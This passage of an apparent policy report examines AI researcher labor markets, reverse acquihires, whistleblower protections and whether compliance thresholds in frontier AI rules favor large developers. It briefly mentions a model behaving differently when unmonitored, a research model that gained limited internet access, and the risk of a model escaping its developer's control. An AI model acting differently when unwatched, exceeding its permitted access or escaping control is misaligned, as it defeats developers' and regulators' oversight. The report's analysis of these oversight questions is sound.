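Broader data also show that AI hiring is concentrated, but that the leading companies change often. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, traced job changes using about 535 million employment records. In 2022, the 10 percent of companies that hired the most people from AI jobs made 73 percent of those hires, up from 56 percent in 2010. The equivalent share for other jobs was about 83 percent. In the United States, 73 percent of the companies at the center of the network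 of AI job changes were still there a year later, compared with 91 percent for other jobs. The records end in 2022. They cover ordinary AI jobs as well as frontier research, so Walmart and JPMorgan Chase are among the ten most central American companies.

High pay doesn't rule out buyer power, because a researcher earning $5 million might be worth much more to the employer. In *Does Monopsony Matter for Innovation?*, Lehr (2026) estimated how much American companies must raise inventors' pay to employ more of them. He looked at hiring that followed a rise in a company's share price, to find cases where the company wanted more inventors rather than cases where more inventors wanted to join. On average, a company that cut pay by 10 percent would lose about 26 percent of its inventors, or about 15 percent if it had a large research staff.

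| Workers | Supply elasticity | Pay as a share of the last worker's value, if employers use all their power |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers (Dube and colleagues) | about 0.1 | 9% |
| Inventors at companies with larger research staffs (Lehr) | 1.5 | 60% |
| Inventors at American listed companies, average (Lehr) | 2.6 | 72% |
| Inventors at companies with smaller research staffs (Lehr) | very high | close to 100% |

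If the 60 percent figure held at frontier labs, the researcher earning $5 million would be worth more than $8 million to the lab. But Lehr's sample contains only listed companies, and he inferred inventors' pay from patents and company accounts, so the estimate may not apply well to private AI labs.

The largest labs have some leverage over researchers who care about more than pay. Axios reports that top researchers also care about access to computing power and influence over what gets built. A researcher who insists on working with 100,000 chips may have only five possible employers, and a lab with plenty of computing power can probably hire that person for less than a startup would have to pay.

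A dominant company might even overpay researchers on purpose. *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) models an established company that raises researchers' pay to keep rivals out. Suppose a startup needs one researcher and will make $100 million if its project succeeds. At a salary of $5 million, the project is worth trying if it has at least a 5 percent chance of success. If the established company raises the salary to $10 million, the project needs at least a 10 percent chance, so some startups never begin.

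In a model by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, an established company has reasons both to underpay researchers and to overpay them, and the reasons to overpay are stronger when the model is calibrated to American data. American patent data also show that when established companies spend more on research, fewer new companies tend to enter the same industry afterward, especially where researchers are hard to attract. This correlation could have other causes. For example, established companies may spend more in mature industries. Still, if established companies are hiring defensively, competition can suffer even while researchers gain from high salaries. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues suggest taxing established companies and subsidizing new ones, which would lower researchers' pay at the established companies.

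At the frontier, the frequent moves suggest that star researchers have the upper hand over any single lab. Their less famous colleagues may not.

### Noncompetes and garden leave

A noncompete clause stops a departing employee from joining a rival for a set period. California courts generally refuse to enforce such clauses, which helps explain how easily researchers move between the labs in San Francisco. Employers elsewhere can use garden leave, which keeps departing employees on full pay but bars them from working for a rival. Truth on the Market mentions reports of elite AI scientists who spent a year on garden leave.

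Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), in *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, compared American states as their noncompete rules changed. They found that stricter enforcement reduced innovation, with the largest effect on the most novel patents. They attribute much of the reduction to knowledge spreading more slowly between companies.

Slower spread has some appeal for a safety regulator, because dangerous methods would also take longer to reach less careful developers. But open-weight models usually catch up with the best closed ones in well under a year, so rivals could match the last model a researcher worked on by other means before the leave ended.

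These restrictions can also keep experts out of oversight work. A clause that covers competitors wouldn't normally stop a researcher from joining a government agency, but a loosely written one might cover a company that tests AI models for a fee. Regulators and auditors already struggle to match the labs' pay. A law could at least exempt jobs in government and independent testing from these restrictions.

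### Buying the team without the company

In a reverse acquihire, a large company hires a startup's key staff but leaves the startup in existence. Microsoft did this with Inflection AI, Google with Character.AI and Windsurf, Amazon with Adept, and Nvidia with Groq. According to *Acquihires and Labor Markets*, a report on a panel of lawyers and economists (McKee and Alhorr, 2026), the buyer usually acquires no shares or assets, so it doesn't have to notify the American government in advance.

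The buyer could hire the startup's staff by offering them better jobs, without paying the startup. Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke (2024), in *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, suggest that buyers pay because buying the startup removes the only other employer bidding for the staff. Their model covers purchases of whole startups, but the same reasoning could apply to a deal that takes the staff and leaves an empty company behind.

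Suppose a researcher produces $10 million of value at a startup and would produce $11 million at a large company. She values working at the startup as much as an extra $2 million, and she would accept any salary of at least $3 million. If the large company tries to hire her directly, the two companies bid against each other and she stays at the startup for $9 million. If it buys the startup first, it pays the owners the $7 million they could have made by employing her at $3 million, and then pays her only $3 million.

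| In millions of dollars | Researcher | Startup's owners | Large company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct bidding | 11 (9 in pay, 2 in enjoyment) | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Acquihire | 3 | 7 | 1 | 11 |

The owners and the large company both gain at the researcher's expense, and the total falls by $1 million because she now works somewhere she likes less. She would have been better off if the large company had never appeared, since even the lowest salary at the startup would have left her with $5 million in pay and enjoyment combined.

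This result depends on the two companies being the only ones that want her. If OpenAI and Anthropic would also pay $10 million, the large company can't hold her to $3 million. The model probably fits a specialized engineer better than a famous researcher. It also treats the team as one person, but real deals often separate the founders from everyone else. Siegel Singh argues that investors and selected staff profit from reverse acquihires while the remaining employees lose the payout they joined the startup for. If candidates come to expect this, startups will find it harder to recruit.

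Large employers can also hurt startups by hiring nearby. Boston University's *Competing for Talent* (2025) finds that large companies crowd out startups in local labor markets, but less so when the two are in similar businesses. It concludes that large companies don't create "kill zones" where similar startups cannot survive.

Competition law usually treats hiring as buying an input, but Hannah Pittock argues in ProMarket that in frontier AI the team may be the competitor. A startup can rent computing from a cloud company, but without its researchers it may have nothing left to compete with. Her view probably understates the importance of scarce chips, but the British competition authority reasoned similarly about Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI. It decided that Microsoft had gained more than it could have by recruiting in the open market, so it treated the deal as a merger. It then cleared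 the deal because Inflection had not been putting much competitive pressure on Microsoft.

### Do large companies hoard talent?

Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian propose in *Talent Hoarding and Upstream Innovation*, a 2025 working paper, that a company might keep researchers mainly so that rivals can't hire them. In their model, a dominant company weighs a researcher's salary against the profit it would lose if a challenger hired that person and made a discovery. If the potential loss is large enough, the company pays the researcher even when it has little useful work to offer. Society then loses whatever the researcher would have discovered elsewhere.

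To test the model, Wu and Qian looked at software companies after a Supreme Court decision weakened their patents. A company that can no longer use patents to exclude rivals presumably has more reason to keep knowledgeable staff from joining them. According to Choo (2026), in *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms*, Wu and Qian found that the affected companies' net hiring rose by 0.31 percentage points a month, mostly because fewer people left. For a company with 10,000 skilled employees, that would be 31 more people a month, or about 370 over a year.

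Truth on the Market objects that the data show only some software companies keeping more skilled employees after the ruling. The idle researchers, blocked rivals and lost discoveries all come from the model. Choo notes that the ruling may have changed how profitable the companies' own projects were, which would give them an ordinary reason to keep employees. Retained staff may also learn things they later use to start companies, as the OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic did.

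Choo suggests a better test, which would compare companies that face similar outside demand for their researchers but differ in their ability to fund research. If the companies less able to fund research kept more people without starting more projects, hoarding would look more likely. Checking this would require companies' internal budgets and project assignments. Even then, investigators would have to show that a rival had a worthwhile project ready.

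At the panel that McKee and Alhorr describe, the Harvard economist Christopher Stanton offered evidence against hoarding. Employees who arrive through acquihires are about 25 percent more likely to leave each year than people the buyer hires directly. For example, if 12 of every 100 direct hires left in a year, 15 of every 100 acquihired staff would. This suggests that buyers can't keep people for long. But as Pittock points out, a researcher who leaves two years later does not bring back the startup or the experiments it would have run.

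A Google economist on the same panel said that complaints about employers suppressing competition for AI staff fit awkwardly with complaints about how much those staff earn. Defensive hiring could reconcile the two for star researchers, but nobody has yet shown that it happens in frontier AI.

American officials nevertheless want to examine acquihires more closely. Truth on the Market's *Acquihires and Antitrust* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson plans to look for features that would bring the deals under merger law. The Justice Department's acting antitrust chief called acquihires a "red flag". According to McKee and Alhorr, the head of the FTC's competition bureau has suggested counting people as "assets", so that companies would have to report large deals before completing them. But under the Clayton Act, human labor is not a commodity, and a former FTC lawyer on the panel thought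 the proposal would face serious legal difficulties.

A reporting duty would be useful for safety even if the FTC never blocked a deal, because a regulator would learn when a team able to build a frontier model was moving to a new employer, possibly one with far more computing. The regulator could also follow individual moves for free through online professional profiles, which Li and colleagues used to build their network. If several experienced researchers joined an unknown company, their profiles might reveal a new lab before it had revenue or a model, unless they hadn't updated them.

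### What staff can tell a regulator

An employee may know things that chip purchase records don't show, such as that a safety test failed, that managers shortened an evaluation to meet a launch date, or that a model behaved differently when nothing indicated that it was being monitored. Brookings calls technical staff "society’s first line of defense and its last" and argues that they can also act faster than any legislature, by changing how a model works or refusing to build it.

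Researchers' power is limited because one person usually can't stop a release and executives control the budget for the next training run. Staff may also want something different from what a regulator wants. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which was responsible for supervising Sam Altman, fired him. Most employees threatened to leave, and their bargaining power got him reinstated within days.

The number of employers affects how safe it is for staff to report their lab. Suppose each frontier lab would independently have a 30 percent chance of hiring someone known for reporting a previous employer. The chance that at least one would is 83 percent with five other labs and 51 percent with two. If the labs share opinions of such people, both chances are lower. A regulator that welcomes having few developers because they are easier to inspect may therefore hear less from their staff.

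High pay can make it easier or harder for researchers to speak out. Those who have already sold millions of dollars' worth of shares can afford to lose their jobs, but those still waiting for shares could lose a lot of money. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take back equity that departing staff had already earned if they criticized the company. It dropped the terms after they became public. Data workers lack researchers' savings and offers from rival companies, so they may need legal protection more, even though they usually know less.

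### Protection for whistleblowers

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. A developer can take serious risks with a model without breaking any law, so an employee who warns the authorities may have no protection.

California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It bars developers of frontier models from punishing an employee for telling a manager or the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices the same danger may have to rely on general whistleblower laws, which protect reports of lawbreaking, and an annotation firm's contractor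 is likely to have even less protection.

A federal draft from June 2026 included whistleblower protections, but the FRONTIER Act, introduced a month later, has none. The bill relies heavily on what companies disclose about themselves, so if a developer hides a critical incident, the government will probably learn of it only from an employee. An employee who told one of the bill's outside auditors something damaging would have to rely on other laws for protection from the employer, which is also the auditor's client.

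A reward could matter more than getting a job back to a researcher who has other offers. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report securities fraud between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects in large cases. If Congress applied the same shares to the FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty of $1 million a day, an employee who exposed a 90-day violation could receive $9 million to $27 million. That is enough to compete with a salary at a frontier AI company, though it might also tempt someone to delay reporting a violation so that the reward grows.

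### The resignations of 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the danger surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

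These departures are hard to show as the cause of any change in either company's behavior. OpenAI stopped training its strongest models in late September, but its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) attributes the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access. In the same month, the voluntary White House accord was reached and the Senate failed to advance two AI safety bills. Most clearly, the resignations informed voters and legislators, which could still influence the stronger bill that Democrats are preparing for 2027.

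Resigning also weakens oversight. Robinson knew how OpenAI prepared its safety reports, but he can't see the ones it writes after his departure. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave. If many left, the remaining employees might be less likely to object or report a problem. Brookings also notes that companies replace people who resign, often with others who hold similar ideas.

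Some employees speak publicly without leaving. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September that he personally put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent, though he judged current models low-risk. The same newsletter reported his estimate alongside Coxon's resignation. A senior researcher whom rival companies would hire can risk speaking out more easily than a junior one.

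### When AI does more of the research

Some researchers told Axios that they expected their bargaining power to shrink as AI took over more of the work in building new models. AI already does much of this work at Anthropic. Its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact share is less certain than the upward trend.

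As AI does more of the work, each employee may understand less of it. Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. An engineer who used to contribute 100 lines a day would now contribute 4,500, which leaves about six seconds per line in an eight-hour day. At that pace, an engineer could easily miss a dangerous change that a colleague would once have written by hand and remembered.

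Developers will also find it easier to do without people who refuse to work on a project. If 20 of a team's 100 researchers object today, the lab may have to delay the project, but it could continue if AI agents could do their work. The few people who direct the agents might become even more valuable, and would know more about the lab's plans than anyone else. A regulator would then depend on fewer potential witnesses, and each would have more to lose by speaking.

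Records of what the agents do could replace some of this lost testimony. Agents act through written instructions and commands, which a developer can store and an outside assessor can search. A law could require developers to keep these records for several years and let assessors read them without requesting particular files. Assessors would still have to know where to look among millions of pages, and an employee who had noticed something wrong would often be the best guide.

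## Whether rules for large buyers protect them from rivals

A government that supervises AI through its largest buyers might protect them from newcomers, even without intending to, because many compliance costs are about the same for a small company as for a large one.

### How a fixed cost favors size

Suppose a safety law costs each developer $20 million a year in audits, lawyers and safety staff. That is only 0.2 percent of a $10 billion budget but 20 percent of a $100 million one. The smaller developer would have to cut research or raise more money.

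Waiting can cost as much as paperwork. If developers had to wait two months for a government test, a large developer could keep selling its older models, but a startup that spent $100 million a year and had nothing else to sell would spend about $17 million before the test was done.

A threshold exempts small developers, so the burden falls on large ones instead. The table compares a rule for all developers with a rule that uses the FRONTIER Act's middle-tier spending test of $1 billion over 36 months, or about $333 million a year. It assumes that each developer meets the bill's other tests and that complying always costs $20 million.

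| Annual AI spending | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% | 0 |
| $330 million | 6% | 0 |
| $340 million | 6% | 6% |
| $3.3 billion | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The threshold spares the smallest lab a serious expense, but it does little to hold back the largest, which still pays only 0.2 percent. Developers just below the threshold are in the hardest position. For example, a developer that has spent $995 million in the past 36 months might consider a $10 million project that would bring in $15 million. It would go ahead without the rule, but crossing the threshold would add $20 million a year in compliance costs, so it would do better to wait until some of its older spending no longer counted.

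A company nearing the threshold could also sell itself to one that already complies, which would pay little extra to cover one more team. A rule meant to spare small companies can therefore make the largest ones larger. ICLE, a research center that generally favors lighter regulation, argues that thresholds in banking have prompted some banks to grow more slowly and others to merge to spread the fixed costs of compliance.

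### Europe's privacy law

The most-studied recent example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It limits how companies use personal data and applies to small companies as well as large ones. The maximum fine is 4 percent of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 million in revenue could in theory owe twice its revenue.

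Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside vendors that websites use to place advertisements, count visitors or host videos. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, connecting as if from France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, sites were using 15 percent fewer vendors. They had mostly kept the biggest ones, so market concentration had risen by 17 percent.

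Both changes had disappeared by the end of the year, except in advertising, where concentration was still about 6 percent higher. That doesn't prove that the law's effect wore off, because vendor use had been growing for years and Johnson and colleagues had no good comparison group to show what would have happened without the law. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have concluded that they could safely add vendors again.

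*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) tracked more than 110,000 websites for the year before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect and the six months after. Google lost business, but less than its rivals did in the markets that depend most on personal data.

| Market | Google's share before the law | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
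| Visitor analytics | 39.4% | +1.4 |
| Advertising | 27.1% | +0.4 |
| Content delivery and software interfaces | 70.6% | −0.4 |
| Video and audio players | 75.8% | −1.1 |
| All services | 29.7% | +0.3 |

These changes are small, and Peukert and colleagues do not attribute them all to the law. They explain that under the GDPR, a website can share liability for what its vendors do with visitors' data, so it has a reason to choose a large vendor with the resources to handle a legal challenge. Google's own compliance costs play little part in their explanation.

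*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) makes the much more dramatic claim that the law drove out about a third of the available apps in Google's store and cut the arrival of new ones by 47 percent. The study tracked 4.1 million apps between 2016 and 2019. It estimated that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the value consumers got from apps by about a third.

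Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google was removing outdated apps from its store at the time, as it had announced in December 2017 that it would. The number of apps in the store fell by more than 116,000 in a single day about two months before the law took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law and nearly as many before it.

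This reply seriously weakens the claim about a third of apps, but it doesn't explain away a survey in which Janßen and colleagues asked 650 German developers about the law. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The law probably did discourage some small developers, but much less than the one-third figure suggests.

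The evidence on fixed costs applies weakly to frontier AI, because the GDPR covered tiny app makers and the FRONTIER Act would exempt companies that small. The effect on customers' choices could carry over better. A hospital that feared a lawsuit might prefer an AI model from a developer with a published safety framework and an annual audit. An exempt startup would have neither, so it could lose customers because of its exemption. It might want a cheaper, voluntary version of the audit.

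### Bank supervision

American bank rules are a closer comparison because they also depend on size. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter rules on banks with more than $10 billion in assets and added more above $50 billion. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) found unusually many banks just below both thresholds. It found no such bunching before the law, or around $20 billion and $40 billion, where the rules didn't change.

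A bank that stays small to avoid a rule gives up profit, so the extent to which banks bunch just below the size threshold shows how costly they think the rule is. Alvero and colleagues estimated that the rules cost a $50 billion bank about $4.2 million a year, or 0.5 percent of its profits. Banks' own estimates were usually much larger. AI developers have a similar reason to exaggerate, so regulators should be skeptical of the cost figures they submit.

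In a simulation based on these estimates, banks above $50 billion gained market share even though they faced the strictest rules. Medium-sized banks held back their own growth, and fewer small banks opened. But the model treats the cost of regulation as a percentage of profits, so it can't show whether a fixed cost hurts smaller banks more.

Studies of actual lending, by contrast, found that a rule for large banks burdened them and helped their rivals. Since the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve has run stress tests, which estimate how much capital a large bank would lose in a severe recession. *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (Cortés, Demyanyk and colleagues, 2018) compared 32 tested banks by how badly they did. Banks that did worse charged small businesses more and lent less in risky areas. Total lending to small businesses did not fall, because smaller, untested banks made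 up the difference and gained market share.

The tests may have hurt young companies. Doerr (2019) found that these companies employed fewer people, relative to older ones, in counties where tested banks had a larger share of the market. Many founders borrow against their homes to start a business. The tested banks had cut back on that lending, and smaller banks evidently did not replace every kind of loan.

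A small bank can make the same $100,000 loan as a large one, but a small AI developer usually can't train a frontier model. If a rule raised the price of the best models, exempt developers would gain customers mainly for ordinary tasks, and they would lose some of that business to Chinese open-weight models. The bunching evidence probably overstates the effect on ambitious labs, because a bank can stay profitable at $49 billion for years, while a lab that capped its spending at $330 million a year would quickly fall behind. The threshold might matter more to a company that trains specialized models and doesn't plan to reach the frontier.

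Companies can also do business through an exempt partner. Dodd-Frank capped the fees that banks with more than $10 billion in assets could charge shops for debit card payments, so financial technology companies offered cards through smaller banks. In AI, a large developer could license its methods to a lab below the threshold in return for a minority stake. The FRONTIER Act counts companies under common control together, but it would probably treat that lab as independent.

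### What compliance with AI rules might cost

In 2021 the European Commission estimated that its planned rules for "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants, would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. Together, that is 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. These rules concern particular uses of AI, so the estimate is little help in predicting what a frontier lab would pay.

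The $20 million used above is at least plausible for a frontier developer. It would pay for thirty safety and legal staff at $400,000 each, plus $8 million in outside audits. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a draft federal bill implied spending about $100 million a year on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. Divided among roughly five frontier labs, that is also $20 million each, although CAISI would also do other work.

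A law costs a company only what the company would not have spent anyway. Leading labs already test their models and publish safety frameworks, so a law requiring both might add $5 million to their costs and $20 million to a newcomer's. Established developers could then support the law partly because they had already paid for most of what it requires.

### The bills that OpenAI and Anthropic promoted

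OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation, published on June 2, 2026, proposed annual independent audits of large frontier developers and mandatory CAISI tests of the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Federal law would replace state laws on the same risks.

The blueprint said that rules should reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". Khan, a policy researcher at the Institute for Security and Technology, replied that the audits and tests would still act as a "tollbooth" when a startup reached the frontier. Whether they protected established companies would depend on where the threshold was and who paid, and the blueprint left both open. She also warned that OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop its tests with the companies it would test. Whoever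 designs the tests largely decides which models count as dangerous, so companies could influence the rules long after Congress passed them.

The framework Anthropic published eight days after OpenAI's would have let the government block or reverse the release of models that failed their tests. A draft bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress, which *Politico* published on October 16, was narrower. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Labs could pay their own evaluators, provided payment did not depend on the results.

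Safety advocates objected strongly to Anthropic’s draft bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. He thought that Anthropic’s business interests had won out over its safety concerns. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the company was on the defensive and had promised revisions. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company admitted the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough".

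Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the draft bill turned the company's published ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wanted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was not persuaded, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it.

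Khan's "tollbooth" is a burden on newcomers, while critics of Anthropic's draft thought it would require too little of Anthropic itself. A law that requires little of anyone can't do much to keep rivals out through compliance costs, but it can still benefit the largest developers by replacing stricter state laws or making Congress less likely to pass a stronger one.

### Why support for a rule proves little

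A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule also hurts a rival. Suppose a law costs an established developer $20 million a year and gives a rival a 10 percent chance of failing. If the rival's failure would be worth $500 million a year to the developer, the expected gain is $50 million a year, and supporting the law makes sense on profit alone. If the chance of failure is only 1 percent, the expected gain is $5 million a year, which is less than the law costs. The developer could publicly support the law in either case, so its support alone doesn't show that it expects to profit.

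A company may also support regulation because it believes the danger is real and wants its competitors to take the same precautions, or because it prefers one federal law to several state laws, as a startup might too. The details of a proposal are usually better evidence of motive than the company's support for regulation. A company that mainly wanted to burden startups would ask for a low threshold and expensive duties. In its blueprint, OpenAI instead asked for narrow coverage and permission to release models when the government was late, which suggests that it was more concerned with avoiding delays to its own products than with burdening startups.

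Measuring the benefit directly would require comparing the funding and growth of labs above and below a threshold, before and after a law. There may never be enough frontier labs to do this well. Even in banking, the Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) did not analyze the $700 billion threshold, because only six banks had been near it. Evidence about AI will probably have to come from individual cases, such as a startup that can show it abandoned a training run because of compliance.

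### When cooperation on safety becomes a cartel

Regulators may want large buyers to act together, for example by refusing to buy chips that can't report their location. Competition law makes this risky. The Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically treat some kinds of agreement as illegal, including those among competitors on the prices they will charge or pay. In 1948 the Supreme Court allowed beet growers to sue sugar refiners that had agreed on what to pay for beets. Courts judge most other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

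A safety motive is not enough to justify an agreement that suppresses competition. An American engineers' society barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Informal encouragement from officials is not enough either. In 1940 the Court ruled against oil companies that had jointly bought surplus gasoline to keep prices up, despite their argument that government officials had known of the buying and approved it.

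| Agreement among large AI developers or chip buyers | Likely treatment in the United States |
|---|---|
| Share methods for detecting dangerous models | Usually lawful if they leave out prices and business plans |
| Develop a common safety standard that each may adopt or ignore | Usually lawful if the process is open and fair |
| Refuse together to buy chips without a safety feature | Risky, because it is a joint boycott |
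| Pause training together | Risky, because it limits output |
| Agree on what to pay for chips, data or annotation | Illegal |
| Agree not to hire one another's researchers | Illegal unless it is a necessary part of a genuine joint project |

A safety standard can also exclude a rival's product. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down plastic pipe. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that they could be liable. Large AI developers could similarly exclude rivals by supporting a safety test that required equipment only they could afford.

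European law allows some agreements that benefit consumers, but a technical purpose doesn't guarantee that an agreement is legal. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers that agreed on a common level of safety could likewise end up doing no more than that level required. In its guidelines, the Commission also considers joint buying unlikely to be harmful when the group has no more than 15 percent of both the buying and selling markets. The five hyperscalers together accounted for roughly 60 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, so they would probably far exceed that limit.

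The simplest way for a government to avoid these problems is to order each company to do the same thing, because the companies then don't have to agree with one another. Separate promises to the government are also safer than a deal between companies, although a company's promise to pause if its rivals do could amount to an agreement. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes both a pact among developers to pause after dangerous test results and a legal requirement to do so, and it treats antitrust law as a serious obstacle to coordination.

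In 2023, Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on what voluntary cooperation antitrust law permits. Congress could go further and exempt such cooperation. The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defense and gives participants a legal defense against antitrust claims. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies.

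An antitrust exemption for AI safety should not cover discussions of prices, pay or planned purchases, because buyers that colluded on these could underpay suppliers as much as a single buyer would. If a regulator needs to know how many chips each developer plans to buy, it should collect the figures confidentially and publish only totals.

### Tiers and phased duties

The simplest remedy for a large jump in costs is to divide it into smaller ones. In 2019 American regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold for large banks with thresholds at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion, plus a separate category for the most important banks. The Cleveland Fed found less bunching below $50 billion afterward, and the rate at which banks grew past that size roughly doubled. Some banks began to bunch below $100 billion, and a few below $250 billion, where the added duties were lighter. Several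 others still crossed both thresholds, but too few to show how much the new thresholds slowed growth.

The FRONTIER Act also has tiers, but an audit is hard to divide because a partial audit may not be useful. The government could instead pay most of the audit's cost in a developer's first year above the threshold, half in its second and none after that. The developer in the earlier example would then have less reason to postpone its $10 million project.

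### Thresholds that can move both ways

A fixed threshold gradually covers companies that lawmakers never had in mind. When Congress capped large banks' debit card fees, the $10 billion threshold applied to about 80 institutions. It now applies to about 130, according to ICLE (2026), because it does not rise with inflation. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that banking associations want regulators to adjust size thresholds automatically.

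The same thing is happening faster in AI. No model on the market had used 10^26 training operations when the Biden administration chose that threshold in 2023. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will be above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But models trained with less computing are also becoming more capable, so raising the threshold could exempt dangerous ones. Maldonado therefore wants CAISI to define frontier models by what they can do and to update the definition regularly.

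A regulator would need the power to raise spending thresholds while lowering computing ones, which the FRONTIER Act does not allow. Such a power would attract lobbying, because one change could save a company $20 million a year. Khan recommends consulting the public and giving reasons when changing binding rules. A formula would leave less room for influence. It could set the spending threshold at 5 percent of what the biggest spender pays, which would be $500 million if that company spends $10 billion and $2 billion if it spends $40 billion. But a model doesn't become safer because another company has spent more, so the formula should apply only to duties meant for the leading companies.

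### Public computing

Public computing would help small developers with the cost of training, which is larger than the cost of compliance. Training a model to 10^26 operations would cost around $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, seven times the illustrative compliance cost of $20 million. At the same price, $20 million would rent about 4,600 H100s for 90 days. A government could offset the first year of compliance costs by offering that much computing to each developer that newly crossed the threshold.

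The offer would do little for a startup that needed lawyers and auditors more than chips. It could also strengthen Amazon and Microsoft if the government rented the chips from them. Free government testing might be a better use of the money, because it would directly remove part of the fixed cost.

### Auditors that the companies don't choose

The FRONTIER Act would let developers hire their own auditors, which could hurt newcomers as well as weaken the audits. Khan notes that few organizations are qualified to audit frontier AI. If there were only three and the biggest labs booked them all, a new developer might be unable to comply at any price. She suggests that the government could do the assessments itself, since there are about five frontier labs.

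*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have government examiners conduct all examinations at first. If enough qualified private organizations emerged, each developer would have a government examiner and a private one of its choice for each type of risk. Eventually the government could assign a second private organization in place of its own examiner. The government would always conduct some examinations itself, and it alone would judge whether a developer's safety standards were good enough.

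ARI would cover developers that had passed 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A $20 million compliance bill would be a very heavy burden for a developer spending $100 million, so it matters who pays the examiners. A levy could make the cost proportional to spending. If covered developers together spent $100 billion a year and examinations cost $200 million, each would pay 0.2 percent of its spending. A developer spending $100 million would owe $200,000, and one spending $10 billion would owe $20 million. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, already charges them fees that rise with their size.

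### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a rule that may have started to protect the companies it covers. ARI's plan would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which is a long time in AI. If Congress passed it in 2027, it would last until 2036, and Epoch AI expects more than 200 models to have passed the computing threshold by 2030. ARI would have the regulator review that threshold regularly in the meantime. Congress could also make the thresholds expire every two or three years while keeping the duties in place.

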